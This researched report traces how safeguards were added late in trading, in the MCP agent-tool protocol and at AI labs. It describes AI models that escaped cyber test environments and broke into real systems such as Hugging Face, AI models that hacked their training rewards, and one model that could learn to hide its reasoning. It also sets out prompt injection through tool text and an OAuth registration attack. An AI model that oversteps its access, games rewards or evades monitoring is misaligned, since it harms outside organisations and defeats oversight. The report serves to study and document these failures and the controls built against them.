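Mistaken orders continued after Knight's loss. A year later, in August 2013, a software problem caused Goldman Sachs to send mistaken orders for some options, according to WatersTechnology's *Nasdaq-Listed Equities, ETFs, and Options Resume Trading After 'Flash Freeze'*. Nasdaq also had to halt trading that week, but because of a failure at the exchange, which a rule for brokers can't prevent.

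These cases show that the rule didn't eliminate failures, but not whether it made them rarer. When a broker's software blocks a bad order, the public usually doesn't hear about it. Exchanges publish records of the trades they cancel as mistakes, so researchers could compare the numbers before and after 2011. But the number could fall even if brokers' own controls were no better, because price bands prevent some of the extreme trades that exchanges used to cancel.

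Market-wide trading halts existed before 2010, but prices didn't fall far enough during the crash to trigger them. In 2012 the SEC approved lower thresholds. According to Sidley Austin's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a 7% fall in the market now stops all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

The halts took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading mostly steadied after one of them, and an analyst quoted in Markets Media's *Stock Swoon Tests Market Structure* said the market's systems were performing as designed. That is a good sign that the halts work under pressure. But investors were selling because of real bad news, so March 2020 is weak evidence about how well the newer controls catch faulty software.

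## AI agents at companies: tools first, permissions later, 2024 to 2026

AI agents at companies reach email, databases and payment systems through thousands of small programs by different developers, often using the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Regulators could limit automated trading by making brokers check orders, but these agents have no equivalent of a broker.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024 with no rules on who could use a tool. The project added an optional login method in March 2025 and began replacing part of it in November 2025. The part being replaced still works in December 2026, and the project's policy is to keep it in the specification until at least September 2027.

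### How an agent calls a tool

An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as "search the inbox" or "pay a supplier". An MCP client is the part of an AI application that connects to servers. If an employee asks the company's invoice agent to find an overdue bill, this happens:

1. The client asks each server for a list of its tools, what each one does and what inputs it needs.
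2. The application gives the model this list along with the employee's request.
3. The model chooses the inbox search and fills in the supplier's name.
4. The client sends the call to the server, which searches the inbox.
5. The server returns the emails it found, and the application adds them to the text the model is working from.

The model may then call a second tool, so an email can lead to a payment. Attackers can hide instructions in a tool's description or results, because the model reads both, and a login check doesn't prevent that.

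Before MCP, each pairing of an agent and a tool might need its own connection, so 20 agents and 50 tools could need 1,000 connections. With MCP, each agent and each tool needs one piece of software, or 70 in total. Every new server also makes MCP more useful to every agent. This network effect helps explain why MCP spread so fast, and it also makes MCP harder to change.

Some servers are local, meaning the application starts them on the user's own computer. Others are remote, and the client reaches them over the internet. A remote server needs a way to tell who is calling, but the first version of MCP did not require authentication for remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to MCP's origins as a tool for local use.

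### Growth and security, version by version

| Date | Security change | Growth at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First version, with no authentication requirement | None yet |
| March 2025 | Optional logins | OpenAI starts supporting MCP |
| June 2025 | Each login token works with only one server | |
| November 2025 | New way for clients to register, with the old one kept | Nearly 2,000 entries in the official registry |
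| February 2026 | | 19,388 public servers with 177,436 tools |
| July 2026 | Old way of registering deprecated | More than 400 million downloads a month |

These figures count different things. The number of servers grew very fast, but not tenfold in three months. The registry figure comes from Agnost AI, a software vendor, which also reports that an unofficial list had 6,490 servers by then. The February count comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which started with 73,338 possible servers and removed duplicates, projects nobody had endorsed and entries that weren't really servers. Stein's count excludes companies' private servers.

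Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that downloads of the software kits developers use to build clients and servers are four times their level at the start of the year. Downloads don't measure the number of users, because one developer's automated systems may download the same kit many times.

The tools also became more powerful. Stein sorted them into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. The last group rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Agents with such tools have deleted live databases by mistake. MCP was mostly used for reading when it had no login rules, so the lack of rules mattered less then than it would now.

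### Logins and the registration problem

The March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol added an authorisation framework (*Key Changes*, 2025). It uses OAuth, the system behind web pages that ask whether an app may access an account. The app sends the user to a login page that shows the app's name. If the user approves, the login system sends a one-time code to the app's return address, and the app exchanges the code for a token that gives it access.

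Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) made authorisation optional. OAuth is mandatory only for remote servers that choose to have this kind of authorisation, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as mandatory from March 2025. Authorisation was still optional in the July 2026 version, according to WorkOS (2026), which sells login software.

Before an app can use OAuth, the login system must have the app's name and return address on record. A developer normally registers these by hand, which is practical when an app connects to a few known services. But an MCP user can point any client at any server. Registering each of 100 clients with each of 1,000 servers might take 100,000 registrations.

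MCP's first answer was dynamic client registration, in which a client registers itself when it connects. Nobody has to approve it, so an attacker can register too:

1. The attacker registers an app with a trusted-sounding name and the attacker's own return address.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the real login page.
3. The victim sees the familiar name and approves.
4. The login system sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for access to the victim's account.

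Self-registration also made it harder to tell agents apart. The Model Context Protocol maintainers explained in a post on client registration that the same application on a Windows computer and a Mac registers twice. If a company's 1,000 employees each used it on two computers, a server could hold 2,000 records for one application.

In November 2025 the maintainers recommended instead that each client identify itself with a web address, where its developer publishes the client's name and return addresses. The login system reads that page when someone logs in. The 100 clients in the example would need only 100 pages, and a login system could decide which websites to trust. But Model Context Protocol (2025) kept self-registration as a fallback so that older software would keep working.

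The new method requires a login system to open a web address supplied by a stranger, who could use this to make it send requests to the company's private systems. The login system also can't confirm that a program on someone's computer is the application it claims to be. The maintainers proposed optional signed statements from the developer to address this second problem.

### What the 96.6% figure means

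Zhou and colleagues tested how well 119 servers handled logins and found a registration flaw in 115 (96.6%). Nearly all of these let anonymous users register any return address, which the attack above requires. Nine of the problems the researchers reported received entries in the public catalogue of security flaws.

This is strong evidence that developers used self-registration carelessly, but it doesn't mean that 96.6% of all MCP servers have the flaw. The researchers found 7,973 live remote servers through search engines for internet-connected machines. Of these, 2,428 used OAuth, and 1,118 of those advertised self-registration. All 119 tested servers came from this last group, because the researchers couldn't automate their tests on the others.

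The researchers had 699 servers left after removing duplicates and those that needed no login. They couldn't test 573 of these, including 316 behind strict company access controls, and they dropped seven more that behaved oddly. The servers they tested were therefore probably less protected than average. Even if none of the untested servers had the flaw, it would still affect about 16% of the 699.

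The researchers also found at least one login flaw on every server they tested. In an earlier study of 100 OAuth providers outside MCP, which Zhou and colleagues cite, 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. MCP seems to have inherited a widespread weakness in OAuth security and made one part of it worse.

Another 3,233 servers, or 41% of the 7,973, had no authentication. Most of those the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them. But one was a company's internal customer database that someone had left open by mistake. Anyone who found it could look up more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

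The study didn't measure how often criminals exploit any of this. The researchers used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's.

### An early control that needed replacing

In their history of internet protocols, which also covers MCP, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond treat the registration problem as an early sign of how hard it will be to add security later. The problem also supports the opposite worry, that early controls may be the wrong ones, because MCP's maintainers added logins within four months and then had to replace the new safeguard.

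Waiting until November 2025 would probably have been worse, since servers would have had eight more months with no standard login. The maintainers could have done better in March by requiring login systems to reject return addresses they didn't recognise. In their later post, they described this kind of restriction as fairly simple and noted that it works with either registration method. Server operators can still add it without moving to the new method.

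Removing self-registration will take much longer than introducing it did. The project deprecated it on 28 July 2026, so new software shouldn't use it. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) allows removal only in a version released at least a year after that. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules the next two versions for 30 March and 28 September 2027, so the September version is the first that could remove it. By then, self-registration will have been in the specification for 30 months, though the project recommended it for only eight of them.

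Even then, servers that use the old method will keep working. Someone will still have to update each one, or the makers of popular clients will have to block connections to them.

### The dispute over local tools

In April 2026 the security company OX Security criticised the way applications start local MCP servers. The application reads a command from a settings file and has the operating system run it. MCP's official software kits don't check whether the command starts an MCP server, so an attacker who can change the settings can run other programs on the user's computer.

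OX Security proposed that clients start only servers with a verified manifest, a file that describes the server and how to launch it. It also suggested a list of permitted commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected".

Bucknall and colleagues explain that the manifest would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Each server's author would have had to publish a manifest, and each client's developer would have had to reject servers without one. Until the manifests were published, a client that enforced the rule would have lost its tools, and any other client would have been no safer.

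The maintainers' main reason for refusing, however, was that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) assumes the settings are trustworthy, so whoever builds the application is responsible for protecting them. The project's security policy points out that a malicious local server can already run any code, because the user has chosen to run the server. The policy also makes companies responsible for isolating local servers if they want to limit what those servers can reach.

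That is a good argument against checking only the command, because an attacker who can choose which server to install can use a permitted command and put the harmful code in the server. The argument is weaker against verified manifests, which could help if somebody competent inspected the servers first. But somebody would have to inspect thousands of servers, and inspect them again after every update.

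Inspecting a server's code once isn't enough. An unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark built up trust over 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address. An inspection of the first version would have found nothing wrong. MCP's official registry has put off scanning servers' code until a later version of the registry, although it lets the community moderate entries.

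Leaving the problem to application developers means many teams have to solve it separately. When Tom's Hardware published its report, only some of the affected products had fixes.

### Big changes are still possible

In July 2026, three months after the dispute, the maintainers did release a version that broke existing software. It removed the opening exchange between client and server, and the sessions that let a server keep track of a conversation. Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that developers who relied on sessions will have work to do. The four main software kits supported the new version on the day it came out.

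This makes it hard to argue that MCP is already too widely used to change. But developers had been asking for this change because it makes large services cheaper and more reliable to run, so those who do the work get much of the benefit. Manifests would require much of the work from server authors, while most of the benefit would go to people who might otherwise install someone else's malicious server.

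The new version also makes some safeguards easier to add. Calls to remote servers now name the tool in a part of the message that network equipment can read easily. A company could send all its agents' calls through one gateway and block the payment tool for every agent but one. The gateway would control access, much as a broker does for share orders. It would still have to read the rest of the message to find a payment's size or recipient, so this doesn't solve the problem Wei and Xiong describe, in which permission to use a tool covers too much.

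Servers can also prompt users for confirmation more easily. Supabase, a database company, had wanted this confirmation before an agent ran a query that would delete data, but the old design didn't suit the way it ran its servers. At least for Supabase, the delay made the safeguard easier to add.

The login rules became stricter too. Clients must check which login system sent a reply when the reply identifies it, and they can't reuse one login system's credentials with another, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which has overseen MCP since Anthropic donated it in December 2025.

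### Will MCP repeat the internet's history?

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that if the developers of agent protocols don't give security enough priority early on, fixing it will become steadily more expensive as more people adopt the protocols. They "do not empirically establish any existing security deficit in MCP", but they argue that the conditions for one are present and call for studies to find out whether it exists.

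They go further and suggest treating the internet's difficulties as a lower bound on what agent protocols could face. Their best evidence is that MCP had more than 70,000 potential servers after about 15 months, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of computers. But the MCP figure is Stein's count before the checks, which removed almost three quarters of the potential servers.

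MCP may also be easier to fix than the internet was. Stein found that servers published by established companies such as PayPal and Google account for only about 5% of the tools but 58% of the downloads. If those companies improved their servers, much of MCP's use would become safer even if other developers did nothing. Coding agents could do some of the work too, since 62% of the servers created in February 2026 showed signs that AI had helped write them.

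However, finishing MCP won't solve every problem. Even if every login works perfectly, a model may still obey an instruction hidden in an email. Bucknall and colleagues point out that nobody has a robust defence against this yet, and that the risk shifts every few months as companies replace their models. In that respect agents are harder to secure than early internet computers, and adding logins sooner would not have helped with this problem.

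Their other concern is who makes the decisions. MCP's two lead maintainers hold their positions for life and have the final say. The Agentic AI Foundation reserves eight of its nine board seats for eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. For the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block can each veto changes to its charter. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, by contrast, a randomly chosen committee of contributors appoints many of the leaders, and contributors can have leaders removed.

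Bucknall and colleagues accept that this power might help security, and they don't accuse anyone of abusing it. A small group can agree on a safeguard quickly, and its members make many of the clients that could enforce it. Claude's directory lists more than 950 servers, which millions of people use every day. If Anthropic stopped listing servers that accept unknown return addresses, their operators would have a strong reason to fix them, as websites did when Chrome began labelling unencrypted pages. But the same few companies could also block a safeguard that was bad for their business.

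### What companies have in place

Researchers have much better evidence about the tools developers publish than about the safeguards companies use with them. One survey of 306 people who build or run agents, summarised by Stein, found that 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person had to intervene.

The survey result is encouraging because it means many companies didn't wait for an accident before limiting their agents. A limit on steps is also easy to change later, but it works best against errors that build up slowly. The invoice agent could read an email, look up a supplier and pay the wrong account in three steps. The survey also doesn't show whether these companies could reconstruct what an agent did or stop it partway through a task.

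Company access controls blocked Zhou and colleagues at 316 (45%) of the 699 servers they couldn't test. Many companies therefore do protect their servers from strangers, but this isn't evidence about what they let their own agents do.

Identity checks look weaker. Zhou and colleagues cite a study which found that servers commonly save one caller's authorisation and reuse it for later calls, whoever makes them. If the company's invoice agent and customer-service agent shared such a server, the customer-service agent could use access that an employee had granted only to the invoice agent. The server's logs might not show which agent had used it.

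Some of this is becoming easier to fix centrally. Anthropic now lets a company's administrators approve a tool once, through the system that already manages employees' logins, and employees then get access based on their groups. This should save the company from configuring each employee's connection separately, and it fits the Singapore Consensus's description of identity moving into shared infrastructure. The approval system controls who can connect a tool, but it doesn't limit what an agent does with it afterwards.

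### Setting standards while the market is young

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to influence these choices before they become harder to change. In January 2026 the government asked for comments on the security of AI agents, and in February NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative has supported a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and a Chinese government research institute have also started work on agent standards.

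This is early compared with most of the cases so far. American railways, for example, had used the link and pin for decades before Congress acted. But MCP already had more than 19,000 public servers when NIST announced its initiative, and a concept paper doesn't require anyone to change them.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments that work through slow, formal committees may find that industry has already settled the matter, as happened with OSI, the internet's official rival. They prefer NIST's approach of working with the protocols that companies already use. They also suggest copying what helped spread web encryption. Free tools could scan and certify servers, the official software kits could warn users before an agent connects to an uncertified server, and large companies or government agencies could refuse to use uncertified servers for important work.

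A purchasing rule of this kind could come fairly quickly, because a large buyer can adopt one without a new law. But the buyer needs a clear definition of a safe server, and MCP's specification still lacks many of the security features that definition would have to include.

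## AI laboratories: promised thresholds and the repairs of 2026

The companies that build the most capable AI models also put off some safeguards, but under published rules. Each company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. Anthropic published the first rules of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

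In July 2026 OpenAI, and then Anthropic, disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Within about six weeks both companies had stopped some of their work and changed how they train and test models. Both companies' released products had safeguards that would probably have prevented the break-ins, but those safeguards were off during the tests.

### If-then commitments

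In 2023 language models did little more than answer questions in a chat window. Strict safeguards against misuse, such as help with biological weapons, would have cost money and blocked harmless questions, and the models couldn't have given much help with such weapons anyway. But AI was improving fast, and a company that waited for an accident might choose its safeguards too late.

Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, describes its approach as conditional, or "if-then", commitments. If a model passes a named level of ability, the company adds stricter safeguards.

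A promised threshold keeps much of the option value of waiting, because the company pays for the strictest safeguards only if the danger appears. People who disagree about how soon the danger will appear can still agree on what to do when it does. A named threshold is also harder to ignore than a general expectation, such as the Federal Railroad Administration's expectation that train control would become cheaper.

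Anthropic also hoped that its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that rivals would copy the policy. It hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act, and that governments would be ready to help by the time the necessary safeguards became too demanding for one company.

Rivals did copy it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists 12 companies with such policies. Eight of the policies included conditions for halting development. Anthropic's is still among the eight, so the list probably predates the change described below. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices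 fit the Californian and European rules.

### Three frameworks compared

| | Anthropic (version 3.3, May 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a model, automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
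| What happens at a threshold | For weapons, Anthropic keeps at least its current safeguards. For the others, it reports on the risk or works towards published goals | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and also during development at "Critical" | A response plan, then a judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| If rivals do less | The strongest safeguards are only recommendations to the whole industry | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival | The judgement can take into account what comparable public models already allow |

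OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses "High" for models that make an existing danger much worse, for example by automating cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It uses "Critical" for models that create a new kind of danger, such as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds "alert thresholds", which should warn the company before a model reaches a critical level. The latest version also tracks some risks at a lower level and raises the security standard for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

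All three companies have been clearer about when to act than about what to do. Anthropic left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined in 2023. Google DeepMind says it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches the relevant level. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. It's reasonable not to design protections for models that nobody has built, but the design work then starts when there is least time for it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't say how sure it has to be that a safeguard works.

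The frameworks also tie many safeguards to release. Google DeepMind requires its safeguards against misuse only when people outside the company will use the model. At the High level for cyberattacks, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. Anthropic never had a formal threshold for cyberattacks. It had kept the subject under assessment, then removed references to it in February 2026, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The incidents that came to light in July were cyberattacks, and they happened before release.

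### Acting without proof in May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, for some of its models. They are mainly meant to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise from using Claude to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic developed classifiers for this, programs that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material.

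Anthropic didn't have proof that any model had crossed the threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon in practice. Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results arrive.

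In May 2025, Anthropic decided that doubt was enough reason to apply stricter safeguards to its models. It still called the evidence ambiguous in February 2026, so if it had waited for proof, the models would have gone without them for those nine months.

Anthropic had also prepared. Its record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan for these safeguards, which its teams were already building by then. This is close to the "prepare, then wait" option in the worked example on the economics of waiting. If Anthropic had started only in May, it might have had to hold back a finished model for months.

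Anthropic reports that the safeguards were feasible and their cost reasonable, though it gives no figure. It also made the job slightly easier on 14 May 2025 by narrowing the standard so that its security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

### Dropping the pause pledge

Anthropic's original policy also required it to pause training "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026.

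Anthropic eased its safety restrictions mainly because of competition. It argued that if it stopped and others didn't, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense with competitors "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Brokers who refused to offer unchecked access to stock exchanges had the same problem until the SEC set one deadline for everyone.

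Anthropic's other reasons were that ambiguous test results had proved a weak basis for persuading anyone else to act, that the US government had become less interested in AI safety, and that some of the safeguards Anthropic might need later were beyond any single company. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND calls its highest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

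The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could mean a very expensive safeguard or a pause. One threshold concerned models that could do all the work of a junior AI researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached that threshold, but said that ruling it out was getting harder and more subjective. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one.

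Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some of them now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own promises and use Anthropic as an excuse. They also argue that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

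However, the pledge was weaker than it looked, because from its second version the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without similar safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they would rather it admit this than leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow. They also value the replacements, which are a public list of safety goals and reports on overall risk every three to six months. But they expect an admission of unacceptable risk in one of these reports to attract far less attention than a broken promise to pause would have.

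In April Anthropic added a sentence to make clear that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

### Anthropic's repairs in the spring

That same month, Anthropic stopped a lot of other work to improve its security. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explains that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Its new Mythos model was valuable enough to attract well-funded attackers, and its staff were using agents on a scale that its older access controls and monitoring couldn't handle.

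Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers stayed for about three months, they spent around 37 person-years on this work, not counting the researchers' time or the postponed features.

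Many of the changes were ordinary controls that a company can build in from the start. Anthropic gave fewer people and programs permanent access to sensitive systems. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing connections unless someone had allowed them, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired old shared systems. The work took months, even though Anthropic owned the systems it was changing.

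The second repair concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. Each task comes in an "environment" that includes a method for scoring the result. If the scoring is flawed, the model can learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. In February 2026 Anthropic had thrown away three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking.

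By spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, because people had to judge each problem that automated checks flagged. Anthropic also found that errors in its code had sometimes caused it to train on a model's written reasoning. It tries to avoid this because it could teach the model to hide what it is thinking.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. One group rebuilt the underlying software and the review process while the environments' creators tested and fixed them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, and restored those only after fixing them.

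An experiment suggests that the overhaul was worth the trouble. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the model would do serious harm to finish a task or raise its score, and none of the public models in the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly. Flawed environments made up a far larger share of its training than they would for any normal model, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm they would have done in the usual mix. Some flawed environments remained after the overhaul, partly because reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

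### One disclosure leads to another

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The models also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets.

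The announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The table shows how quickly both companies then acted.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Discloses the Hugging Face incident | |
| 23 July | | Starts its search and stops all cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | | Has identified three incidents |
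| 27 July | | Notifies its testing partner and the organisations affected |
| 30 July | | Publishes its findings |
| 7 August | Pauses work on its Astra model that doesn't meet new security requirements | |
| 18 August | Announces a two-week training pause and wider monitoring | |
| 28 August | Restarts its largest training run | |
| 31 August | | Reports that tests and most training are running again |

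Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude got into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. The tests ran on systems built by an outside partner, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, these systems had an internet connection that neither knew about.

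The earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January. The company found it in August, in a set of test runs it had overlooked, while gathering records for an outside review. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

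Anthropic had kept good records and found three incidents within two days of starting to look. Until then, it had mostly checked only a sample, after the tests had finished. The evidence was there but nobody had read it, as with the emails that warned Knight Capital's staff. Logs shorten the delay only if people or software check them regularly.

Anthropic had trouble finding evidence, but OpenAI had more direct warnings and had trouble responding to them. In late May an internal team saw that models in testing had reached the open internet, and in June an alert failed to stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The key events leading to the break-in took place in the second week of July, so OpenAI had about six weeks to act on the first warning.

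No one can know how long Anthropic's incidents would have stayed hidden if OpenAI had kept quiet. Anthropic urged other laboratories to search their records, and Meta has since reported that its models also broke into real systems during testing. Companies have an obvious reason not to publish these incidents, so later disclosures depended heavily on OpenAI going first, after a break-in at another company that it couldn't easily have hidden.

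Outside reviewers have had uneven access. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the part of its incident from 7 to 13 July. The agents broke into OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July, after that period. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers records from outside the incident periods and lets employees share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension.

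### What the spring work missed

Anthropic had spent months improving security before July, but by its own account the work had left out tests, especially those on partners' systems. The work protected Anthropic's computers from attack, while the break-ins started in a test environment and reached strangers' computers. The main protection against such break-ins was the environment's settings, and when those were wrong, there was little else to prevent them.

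The missing controls were mostly simple. Anthropic lists checking every internet connection before a test, watching the test as it runs, and telling the model which systems it may access. Checking the connections might have prevented all four incidents, since Anthropic believes none would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. It would surely have been less disruptive than stopping every cybersecurity test in the company.

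Stronger safeguards already existed. Anthropic's released models come with classifiers that would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic had left its classifiers off because the tests were meant to measure everything a model could do. Testing without them is a sensible way to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it becomes more dangerous as models improve.

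Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After further study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. It also regretted its strong claims about what Claude believed. The first diagnosis would have supported a fairly quick repair. Sealing the test environments deals with these incidents, but a reckless model could still do harm elsewhere.

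### The repairs after July

While its tests were stopped, Anthropic built a monitor that runs during tests and blocks a model's action, ends the task and alerts a person if the model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. Anthropic moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It also paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a similar monitor. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, though some environments still needed human review or an improved monitor.

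Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a common set of practices. Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this each time. They should also give the model written limits and monitor it live. Anthropic can insist on this because it controls who can use its unreleased models.

When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the incidents, the live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A different set, which reviews records afterwards, would have missed one of the three July incidents. Anthropic ran this test itself on cases it already knew about, so the results are only a first indication of how well the monitors will work.

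OpenAI's repair was mainly to extend its monitoring. It already monitored its frontier training runs and its staff's use of its best models, which it had considered the riskiest work. But it hadn't monitored every training run or other use of a model with tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as a model called Sol.

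The new system runs its most resource-intensive checks only when lighter ones find something suspicious. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. That rule addresses the failure in June, when an alert didn't stop the evaluation.

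OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and held back its largest training run for longer. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said, "I think it is a good time to slow down," in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz.

### OpenAI's highest threshold

During these repairs, OpenAI had to apply its framework to Astra, a new model that had no part in the Hugging Face incident. On 7 August it announced it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Like Anthropic in 2025, it acted before it was sure. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation, limits on network access and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent.

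Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of its hacking abilities. The threshold changed what the company did, which is good evidence that if-then commitments can work. But OpenAI wrote the new requirements and paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet them.

On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. OpenAI also judged the safeguards good enough for release. In tests that tried to trick it into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

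In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting the document in mid-August, when it already suspected that Astra had reached that level. Axios notes in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that most of the framework's Critical thresholds date from 2023. OpenAI had identified the danger years earlier but worked out many of the safeguards in a few weeks, while the model was already in training.

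### Why the repairs were fast, and who paid

American railways took 12 years to install train control, partly because each company's equipment had to work on the others' tracks. Anthropic and OpenAI were mostly changing systems they owned, so they didn't have to wait for a rival to adopt the same control. Stopping a training run also wouldn't strand passengers, as stopping trains would. Much of the technology already existed, since both companies had monitors and classifiers they could adapt or extend.

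Both companies slowed down in the same weeks, which helped. Anthropic had argued in February that pausing alone would let competitors get ahead, but in August it paused some work though no rule required it to. The pauses were short and partial, and its main rival was pausing too, so they don't refute the February argument. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* points out that neither company was actually stopping. A company that had to halt its best model for a year while others continued would face a much harder choice. Anthropic now calls for a lawful, verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together.

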